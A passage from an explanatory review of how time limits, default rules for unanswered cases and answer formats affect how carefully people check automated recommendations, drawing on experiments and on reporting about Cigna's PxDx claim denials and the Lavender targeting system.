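
When a bag contained a weapon, hurried participants uncovered about as much of the image as the others, but faster. When it didn't, they uncovered less before stopping. People given 10 seconds uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of a safe bag than of a dangerous one, compared with 16.8 points more for people given 5 seconds. The aid also led people to stop earlier on safe bags, whatever the deadline. Hurried participants therefore declared bags safe on less evidence, as the search model predicts. Their criterion for reporting a weapon rose,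 and their miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, while their false alarm rate was only 4.0 points higher.

Hurried people also did better where they expected to find a weapon. Without telling the participants, the researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. The group with 5 seconds was 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while the group with 10 seconds found weapons equally well anywhere in the image. At the bank, a hurried reviewer might still catch the kinds of fraud she sees every week but miss a new kind.

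These measures concern bags, but Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* used a task closer to reviewing an AI's recommendations. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. They detected fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25, according to the summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Halving the time can therefore make people miss errors they would otherwise catch, but the detection rate alone doesn't show whether they deferred to the automation or judged less well.

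### Whether the person or the AI goes first

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the timing of the advice matters. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the case. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance if it matched an AI recommendation that was wrong or second-best.

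In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers on the screen or without.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice shown with the puzzle** | 41% | 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| **Advice shown after a first answer** | 36% | 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| **No advice** | – | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

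The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence that a deadline can make people accept more bad advice. Accuracy barely fell, which suggests people weren't rejecting much more of the AI's best advice. That fits the anchoring account better than it fits closer boundaries alone. But Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people rejected the best recommendations, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from their results. The advice also helped hurried participants, whose accuracy fell by 15 percentage points without it.

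Over-reliance rose much less under the timer among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Another group saw the advice alongside some puzzles, after giving a first answer on others, and not at all on the rest. Over-reliance in that group didn't rise under the timer (50% without it, 44% with it).

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 participants each worked in four five-minute blocks, two with timers and two without. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was small partly because people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. Habits formed under a deadline may therefore last for a while after an employer lifts it.

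Participants who over-relied on the AI more than most in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The other participants did equally well both ways and were faster when they saw the advice immediately.

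In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) separated two periods that most experiments time together. Participants studied a case and answered, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Shortening the time to study the case had no consistent effect across tasks on how often people followed the AI. Shortening the time for the final answer usually made them follow it less. People generally stuck to their first answers.

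The anchoring account fits both this result and that of Swaroop and colleagues, although the two look like opposites. People need time to move away from the first answer, whether they saw it from the AI or committed to it themselves, so a short deadline makes them more likely to keep it.

The same distinction may help explain a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2020), in which each participant had 4.5 seconds to inspect some X-rays and 9 seconds for others. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance as much with the aid as without it. In a second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure hurt only the people who had no aid. The time limit applied to the inspection, so people who had looked too briefly could still use the advice to correct themselves. Less time did not improve overall results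 in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Salatino and colleagues also showed the AI's advice late, after participants had read the scenario. They asked 36 military cadets and officers, acting as drone operators, to decide within either 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack. The researchers had expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but they report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. This is weak evidence about over-reliance, because attack rates don't show whether people followed faulty recommendations. Time pressure slightly reduced how responsible participants felt for their decisions, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Having the AI reduced this rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1.

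### Leaning more without being fooled more often

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when the countdown was running. Their average weight of advice, measured without regard to direction, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In a separate statistical model, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

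Some of this increase was probably sensible. Without the AI, the experts' average error grew from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown, so their own estimates deserved less weight. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on the AI that gives the smallest expected squared error is

s² ÷ (s² + t²)

where s is the typical size of the person's error and t is the typical size of the AI's. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as that of an unhurried expert. The best weight would then be 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The experts' reliance rose by about the same amount.

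Time pressure also didn't make automation bias more common. Inaccurate advice overturned a correct first estimate in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

The mistakes were larger under time pressure, however, with final estimates averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. But each condition had only 19 of these mistakes, and their size varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also note that pathologists usually feel hurried because of heavy caseloads, not an on-screen countdown, so they may behave differently at work.

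### When people choose whether to ask

The bank's reviewer has no choice about seeing a recommendation, but other people can decide whether to consult an AI, and a deadline might affect that decision too. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and a chatbot they could consult. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

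In Shaw and Nave's first study, 359 people worked on puzzles without a time limit. People without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with one got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

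In the second study, 485 people did the same kind of task, and about half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle. The group with the time limit didn't consult the chatbot more or follow it more than the other group did, which suggests that deadlines don't simply make people defer.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
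| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Under the time limit, people followed the chatbot's correct advice much less often, and no other change in following was large. People could hardly tell good advice from bad with or without the limit. Treating all the answers as one person's gives a d′ of about 0.2 without it and −0.1 with it. The deadline's effect on how selective people were was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the margin of error leaves room for a substantial loss. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so part of the drop may come from people who ran out of time before entering the chatbot's answer.

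When Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, they did find more surrender under time pressure (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). That analysis compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves. Under the time limit, the share who rejected the advice and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%, while the share who rejected it but got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. Much of the apparent increase in surrender therefore comes from people who overrode the chatbot but had no time to work out the answer. This would matter less at the bank, where the reviewer can stop a suspicious payment without knowing where the money should have gone.

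Time limits of hours may have a different effect from limits of seconds. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded what each developer did and simulated the steps an average developer would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so a developer who took six steps instead of ten scored 0.4. The average was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with less time also reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less.

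Another sign of reliance, the share of AI-written code in the result, was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Reported mental effort, also a sign of reliance, was about the same in both groups. Padmakumar and colleagues were mainly testing their new score. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance and treated the higher score as a sign that their measure works, so their result isn't fully independent evidence for that assumption. It also doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the developers caught.

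### Whether rewards or extra time restore scrutiny

In their third study, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Nobody had a time limit. The participants given incentives and feedback overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

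If the answers are again treated as one reviewer's, d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, a real improvement in discrimination, while c falls only from 1.0 to 0.8. This supports the view that people check when checking pays, and counts against the idea that they had become unable to question the AI's answer. But the screen also showed feedback on how often the chatbot was wrong, which might have made people more careful even without the money. Even the rewarded group followed more than half of the wrong advice. They got 46% of those puzzles right, whereas people with the same rewards but no chatbot got 64% right.

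Higher stakes don't always make people better at rejecting wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. About half heard that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The others heard that it was mild, and had a smaller bonus and an easier target. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI, yet accepted more of its wrong diagnoses.

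Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right, while Johnson's bonus depended on the total score. The X-rays may also have been too hard to check. Raising the loss from a missed fault has little effect when a check is very unlikely to find one, according to the cost-benefit formula in the previous section.

Johnson also examined whether people who took longer used the advice better. With low stakes, they mostly kept their own answers. When decision time was one standard deviation longer, the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong were roughly three times as high, and the odds of adopting the AI's correct diagnosis were about 40% lower. Extra time therefore went with less deference but not clearly with better judgement. With high stakes, Johnson reports that people who took longer deferred more to wrong advice, but his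 estimates suggest almost no relationship between time and keeping a correct answer.

Nobody in Johnson's experiment had a deadline, and people tend to spend longer on cases they find difficult. The figures therefore can't show what would happen if an employer gave everyone more time or made them wait before accepting a recommendation.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | What the clock limited | When the advice came | Effect of less time |
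|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Finding a target | Before the decision | More dependence; good or bad depending on the aid |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Solving a puzzle | With the puzzle | Much more over-reliance |
| Swaroop and colleagues | First and final answers | After a first answer | Slightly more over-reliance |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating a percentage | With the image | More weight on the advice; wrong reversals equally common |
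| Rieger and colleagues | Searching an X-ray | Before the search | Lower sensitivity; no extra dependence |
| Cao and colleagues | The final answer | After a first answer | Usually less following |
| Shaw and Nave | Solving a puzzle | When the person asked | No more following of wrong advice; less of correct advice |

The order of the advice and the period that the clock limits explain much of this, but not all of it. Rieger and colleagues showed the advice first and still found no extra dependence, perhaps because their participants could do the search fairly well in 5 seconds. Swaroop's participants needed more than a minute for a puzzle without time pressure. Following the AI is the obvious way to finish a task that can't be cut short without failing, such as working through a chain of logical rules, where stopping halfway gives no answer. A screener who has looked at only half of a bag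 can still form some opinion.

The effort of consulting the AI also matters. In most of these experiments the advice was already on the screen, so following it was the fastest option. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and get an answer within the same 30 seconds, which may be why they didn't turn to the AI more when hurried.

The effect of a time limit can also depend on how the AI explains its advice. When people sorted genuine reviews from spam with an AI's help, some combinations of time limits, financial incentives and explanation type improved how they used the advice, while others made it worse. Results from an interface without explanations may therefore not apply to one with them.

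The experiments also differed in what happened when time ran out. Swaroop's timer turned red and kept counting, and participants could still answer. In Rosbach's experiment, the screen restricted what the experts could do once time was up. In the luggage experiment with 5 and 10 seconds, Rieger and colleagues told participants that an unanswered image would count as "no weapon", much as a bank might release a payment if nobody responds. This rule may explain some of the rise in the hurried group's criterion, because participants could easily clear a bag by letting the clock run out. One participant in that group never pressed the key for a safe bag and waited each time instead.

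## Timed vetoes and caseloads that leave seconds per decision

Any system with a deadline needs a rule for cases that nobody answers in time. In the luggage experiment the rule was to clear the bag, and at the bank it is to release the payment. The bank could instead hold the payment until someone approves it, and that choice may matter more than the length of the countdown.

### Approval and veto

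Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles remotely. Their scale of ten levels of automation is still commonly used to describe how much a machine may do without a person. Cummings and Mitchell's version, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
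|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Picks out a few options |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
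| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. A person who approves or rejects every case in time gets the same result from both. If she doesn't answer, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead. The bank's screen works at level 6, even though it has an Approve button.

Suppose 2,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, arrive while the reviewer is away from her desk. If the bank holds unanswered payments, it blocks all of them, including the 1,900 honest ones. If it releases them, every fraud goes through. The table also shows the results if she answers half of the payments in time and is as accurate as reviewer A in the first section, who rejected 60% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones.

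| | Frauds paid | Honest payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers none; bank holds** | 0 | 1,900 |
| **Answers none; bank releases** | 100 | 0 |
| **Answers half; bank holds** | 20 | 1,045 |
| **Answers half; bank releases** | 70 | 95 |

She judges equally well in the last two rows, with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.5 on the payments she answers. But counting the unanswered payments as her decisions would make her d′ appear to be 0.7 and her c −0.5 when the bank holds them, and both appear to be 1.1 when it releases them. Researchers who want to measure scrutiny therefore need to count timeouts separately.

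For payments that nobody examines, holding is the cheaper rule when

(share faulty × cost of a miss) > (share sound × cost of a needless stop)

With 5% of payments fraudulent, a missed fraud would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is plausible if the stop only delays a payment until the afternoon, but less so if the customer loses a house because the deposit arrived late.

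Holding unanswered payments protects the bank when the reviewer is absent, but if she presses Approve without reading, all 100 frauds go out under either rule. A level 5 system may even encourage this, because work piles up until she presses the button.

### What the experiments compared

Few experiments have directly compared approval with a timed veto. Cummings and Mitchell came fairly close. In their study, 12 people, recruited for their drone, military or flying experience, supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software, so each version had only three users. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

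In three versions, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. The first listed the schedule as text, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, making it level 4. The fourth version armed and fired by itself, but first displayed a box that gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto the action. No version used level 5, in which the computer proposes each shot and waits for approval.

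Commanders sometimes cancelled a target during the mission and announced the change in a chat window. An operator with the veto version then had to connect the message with a box that appeared elsewhere on the screen. If she didn't, the drone would fire at the cancelled target.

The 12 participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy session. Each person had nominally three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 7 in 36 and 1 in 24. People with the veto version made more of these mistakes than those with the timeline or the schedule suggestions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

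Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto group had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. But people with the text version also hit more cancelled targets than the two middle groups, and automation bias can't explain their mistakes because they fired every weapon themselves. With three people per group, one careless participant could have produced either result.

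People who used the veto had less to do and answered questions about the current situation somewhat better than the others, although the difference in answers was only marginally significant. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. In the busy session, their overall mission scores were similar to those of the text and timeline groups. The group that received schedule suggestions scored worst, mainly because its members kept asking to postpone strikes, which added to their workload.

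Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent, exception and manual control in people supervising up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, their first study found the best performance and situational awareness under consent, but a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Earlier tests of a decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles suggested a risk of automation bias, and more automation did not always improve the controllers' performance.

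Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that people will notice a faulty plan. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out in an unsuitable way. The pilots had to consent before the automation acted, but they often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure.

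The pilots were particularly bad at noticing when the automation had misapplied an instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot who approves a descent may have a clear idea of what the aircraft will do, but that idea may be wrong. More time would help her only if the display showed how the aircraft's planned actions differed from what she expected.

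The study had no veto group, so it can't show whether a veto would have done worse. Because every descent contained a conflict, it also can't show how often pilots would have blocked a sound plan. Overall, the evidence slightly favours approval for catching faults, mainly because of Ruff's first study. Approval also gives the operator extra work, and nobody has measured that work well enough to say when it outweighs the faults caught.

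In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred automation that acts only with their explicit approval, and they usually gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, which lets the automation act first, when time pressure and workload were high or the task was less critical. Time pressure also made the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment more likely to miss the automation's mistakes. In the survey, 78% said automation had surprised them at some point.

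### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many reviewers never see a countdown, but their employer gives them a number of cases to finish, which limits how long they can spend on each. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

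The process, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), uses software to compare the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software flags the claim for denial. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

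Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 of them in two months. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, too little to read the files carefully. The process formally requires approval before action, because a doctor must sign each denial, but if the former employees are right, her signature added almost nothing to the software's decision.

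PxDx also shows how much a default can matter when nobody reviews individual claims. Reviewing a claim could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it used to pay many cheap claims without review. PxDx allowed it to refuse some of them without opening the file. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx. An internal presentation noted that the company was then paying for every such test without review, and estimated that the change would lead it to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Nobody would read the files under either policy, but thousands of patients or their doctors would no longer be paid.

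Cigna (2023) replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple process that speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it used PxDx for about 50 tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. It said that its medical directors did review claims whose codes didn't match and had no incentive to deny them. It added that nobody is refused care, because the check comes after treatment, and that a doctor can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

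The 94% figure is weak evidence of how carefully the doctors worked, because the software approved those claims without them. Cigna also said that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. This limits what the case shows about AI, since people may trust a fixed list of codes for different reasons than they trust a model's prediction. But doctors can also sign off on a simple rule's output without reading it, so Cigna's description doesn't answer the complaint about rubber-stamping.

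Doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per case could have checked very little, but that average doesn't reveal how many denials were wrong. If the list is medically sound and the codes are right, denials can be correct even when nobody opens a file. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* defends Cigna partly on these grounds. It points out that Medicare and other insurers also have rules matching tests to diagnoses, and that the published account of one patient's denied vitamin D test left out important clinical details.

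That patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One reversal can't establish an error rate. Appeals as a whole may not either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to challenge a PxDx denial, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. A better test would be for independent doctors to examine a random sample of denied claims.

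Cigna also set short times for decisions before treatment, when a hurried mistake could delay care as well as leave someone with a bill. A later ProPublica article, republished by the American doctors' organisation PNHP, described the company's internal dashboards from early 2022. The dashboards listed four minutes for approving an expensive procedure or medicine in advance and four and a half minutes for deciding about a patient's discharge from hospital. Some medical directors objected that they couldn't do the job well in four minutes.

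#### The lawsuit

Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

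The judge let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans and competed unfairly. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that he did so in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor assess whether care is needed. This makes the doctor's role central to the case. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

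The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that a third plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two who want to represent a larger group. Filed later that month, it proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should proceed as a class action, with written arguments on that question continuing until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the stipulation was filed, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

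### Lavender's reported twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during its bombing of Gaza. He cited six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said that, early in the war, they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

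The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers and the military therefore disagree about what the system did and how carefully people checked it.

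To estimate how many people Lavender marked wrongly, which the 20 seconds alone can't show, Abraham relied on sources who said the military had checked a sample by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that figure is correct, about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked were marked wrongly, and checking their sex would spare only the women among them. The estimate depends on anonymous accounts of an internal check and on how the military defined a militant.

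If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was a level 5 system, since no strike went ahead without approval. But this approval requirement would have offered little protection, because officers approved targets based on one fact that had almost nothing to do with whether the person was a militant. Spending much longer than 20 seconds on that check would not have made them any better at spotting a mistaken target.

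### When events set the deadline

Employers and commanders may reply that they don't always choose the time limit. In Sheridan and Verplank's undersea vehicles, some movements needed correcting before a picture could reach the operator and her command could travel back, so the machine had to make those corrections itself. Similarly, a missile defense system that waits for approval may not act before the missile lands.

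In such cases a quick veto can be safer than a slow approval, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose 5% of a machine's proposed actions are faulty and each fault that gets through costs 1,000. A hurried reviewer with a veto catches 30% of the faults, while an unhurried reviewer who must approve each action catches 60%. Leaving false alarms aside, faults cost an average of 35 per action with the veto and 20 with approval. But approval also delays every sound action. If w is the cost of delaying one, approval is better when

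20 + 0.95 × w < 35

or when w is below about 16. A delayed bank transfer may well cost less than that relative to a fraud. A delayed response to a missile could cost as much as the worst mistake, and the veto would then be the better choice, even though it catches half as many faults.

The argument doesn't apply well to Cigna, because PxDx reviews took place after treatment and taking another day over a denial would have harmed few patients. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an administrative hassle and would mean hiring many more doctors. That is a real cost, but the company could choose to pay it. In Gaza, the officers described pressure from commanders to produce more targets. The risk that a militant will move before a longer check is finished would justify haste only for targets who were about to move, and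 only if the military had good reason to think they were militants.

Even when events set the deadline, the designer still chooses what happens when it expires. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a timed veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but more acceptable for reconnaissance, where a mistaken action does less damage. When time runs out, a drone could keep circling, or a bank could hold only the payments it can't recover later. Whether a mistake is undone also depends on whether anyone tries. Patients can appeal a denied insurance claim, but Cigna expected 95% of them not to.

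## Does a yes-or-no answer reduce scrutiny?

The reviewer at the bank can only approve or reject a payment, but this binary choice is not the only possible reason she might let a fraud through. Her screen shows her the AI's recommendation before she has thought about the payment. Rejecting a payment makes more work for her than approving it, and she may see nineteen honest payments for every fraudulent one. Any of these could make her approve too readily, and adding a third button would not change them.

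### A report or an instruction

An AI can report findings or give instructions. At the bank, a finding might be "this payee's account is six days old" and an instruction might be "release this payment". Sarter and Schroeder compared findings with instructions in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it.

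Both the status display and the command display helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Unlike a wrong command, a wrong status report still leaves the pilot to work out a response, which gives her a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But the groups were small, and the experiment measured how well pilots coped with the ice, so it can't separate poorer judgement from a greater readiness to obey.

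In a word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. All five groups answered yes or no, so the number of answer choices can't explain the differences between them.

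| | Change in criterion (c) compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present (a lower criterion), but overall accuracy and sensitivity (d′, the ability to tell whether a theme was present) did not differ significantly between groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different, so expertise did not protect them from the shift toward a lower criterion.

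This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may have done little harm. Their participants were initially very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a c of about 1.16. If half of the puzzles contained their theme and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best c would be 0. The recommendations moved people towards that value. With a d′ of 1, for example, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of themes that people find from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%.

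The shift also doesn't show that people accepted more bad advice, because anyone who followed a recommendation of "absent" would have said "present" less often.

The evidence for leaving out the recommendation is weaker than the table suggests. The shift of −0.09 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true shift could be as large as the −0.19 for a plain recommendation. People without a recommendation also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with a plain one, and were no more accurate overall. Their sensitivity did improve the most with practice, which might interest an employer who wants reviewers to get better at the job.

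People may not have those extra twenty seconds in an emergency. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians whether simulated trauma patients needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians heard a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had 30 more seconds to finish answering. They had no AI for some cases, a display of the important findings for others, and a display that also made recommendations for the rest. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

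The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with findings and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With findings alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, so these results are not clear evidence that adding recommendations helped.

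The timing also makes the result hard to interpret. The recommendation appeared only when the spoken report ended, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had moved on to the next case before then. Answers that clinicians settled on before the report ended were correct 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% of the time in cases with findings alone. Up to that point, the AI had shown the same kind of information in both, so part of the apparent benefit may be due to chance or a difference between the cases.

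Clinicians who had already answered rarely changed their minds. They abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in 2 of 31 decisions, and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 15 of 66. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) argues from studies with pilots that AI should help with the steps leading up to a decision and introduce any recommendation towards the end. The trauma cases suggest that a late recommendation protects people from bad advice but also leaves much of the good advice unused.

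### What a third answer adds

A yes-or-no choice records a reviewer's decision but not how sure she was. Suppose a bank reviewer examines a payment closely, puts the chance of fraud at 30%, and approves it. The bank's record looks the same as if she had put the chance at 1%, so the bank loses information even though she checked carefully. Developers who train AI on people's choices between two answers lose information in a similar way.

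Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, came closest to isolating the effect of answer format. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images, participants identified cancerous white blood cells called blasts. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled in every group. Asking for probabilities reduced the number of missed blasts. However, participants had no AI advice to accept or reject, and giving a probability is different from having a third button alongside yes and no.

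Probabilities also allow a correction that yes-or-no answers don't. People tended to understate the chance of a blast, and averaging their answers did not remove the error. Epping and colleagues therefore compared the stated probabilities with the truth on images whose answers they knew, and used the result to adjust the rest:

log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. Raising a moves every estimate up, and raising b pushes estimates further from 50%. If a and b are both 1, a stated 20% becomes 40% and a stated 50% becomes 73%. Correcting the crowd's combined probabilities substantially reduced errors and improved calibration. A bare "no" can't be adjusted like this because it doesn't show how close the person came to saying "yes".

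If the bank's reviewer entered a probability of fraud instead of yes or no, the bank could set the criterion itself. For example, it could hold every payment she rated above 10%, including one she rated at 30%. Her d′ would be no higher, but the bank could choose how many frauds to risk in order to reduce delays.

A button for referring doubtful payments to a colleague would work differently. Reviewer A from the first section has a d′ of 1.5 and handles 2,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. With the new button, she might approve a payment if the evidence of fraud is below the midpoint between the two bell curves, reject it if the evidence is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint, and refer everything in between.

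| | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or refer |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds she approves | 40 | 23 |
| Honest payments she rejects | 190 | 23 |
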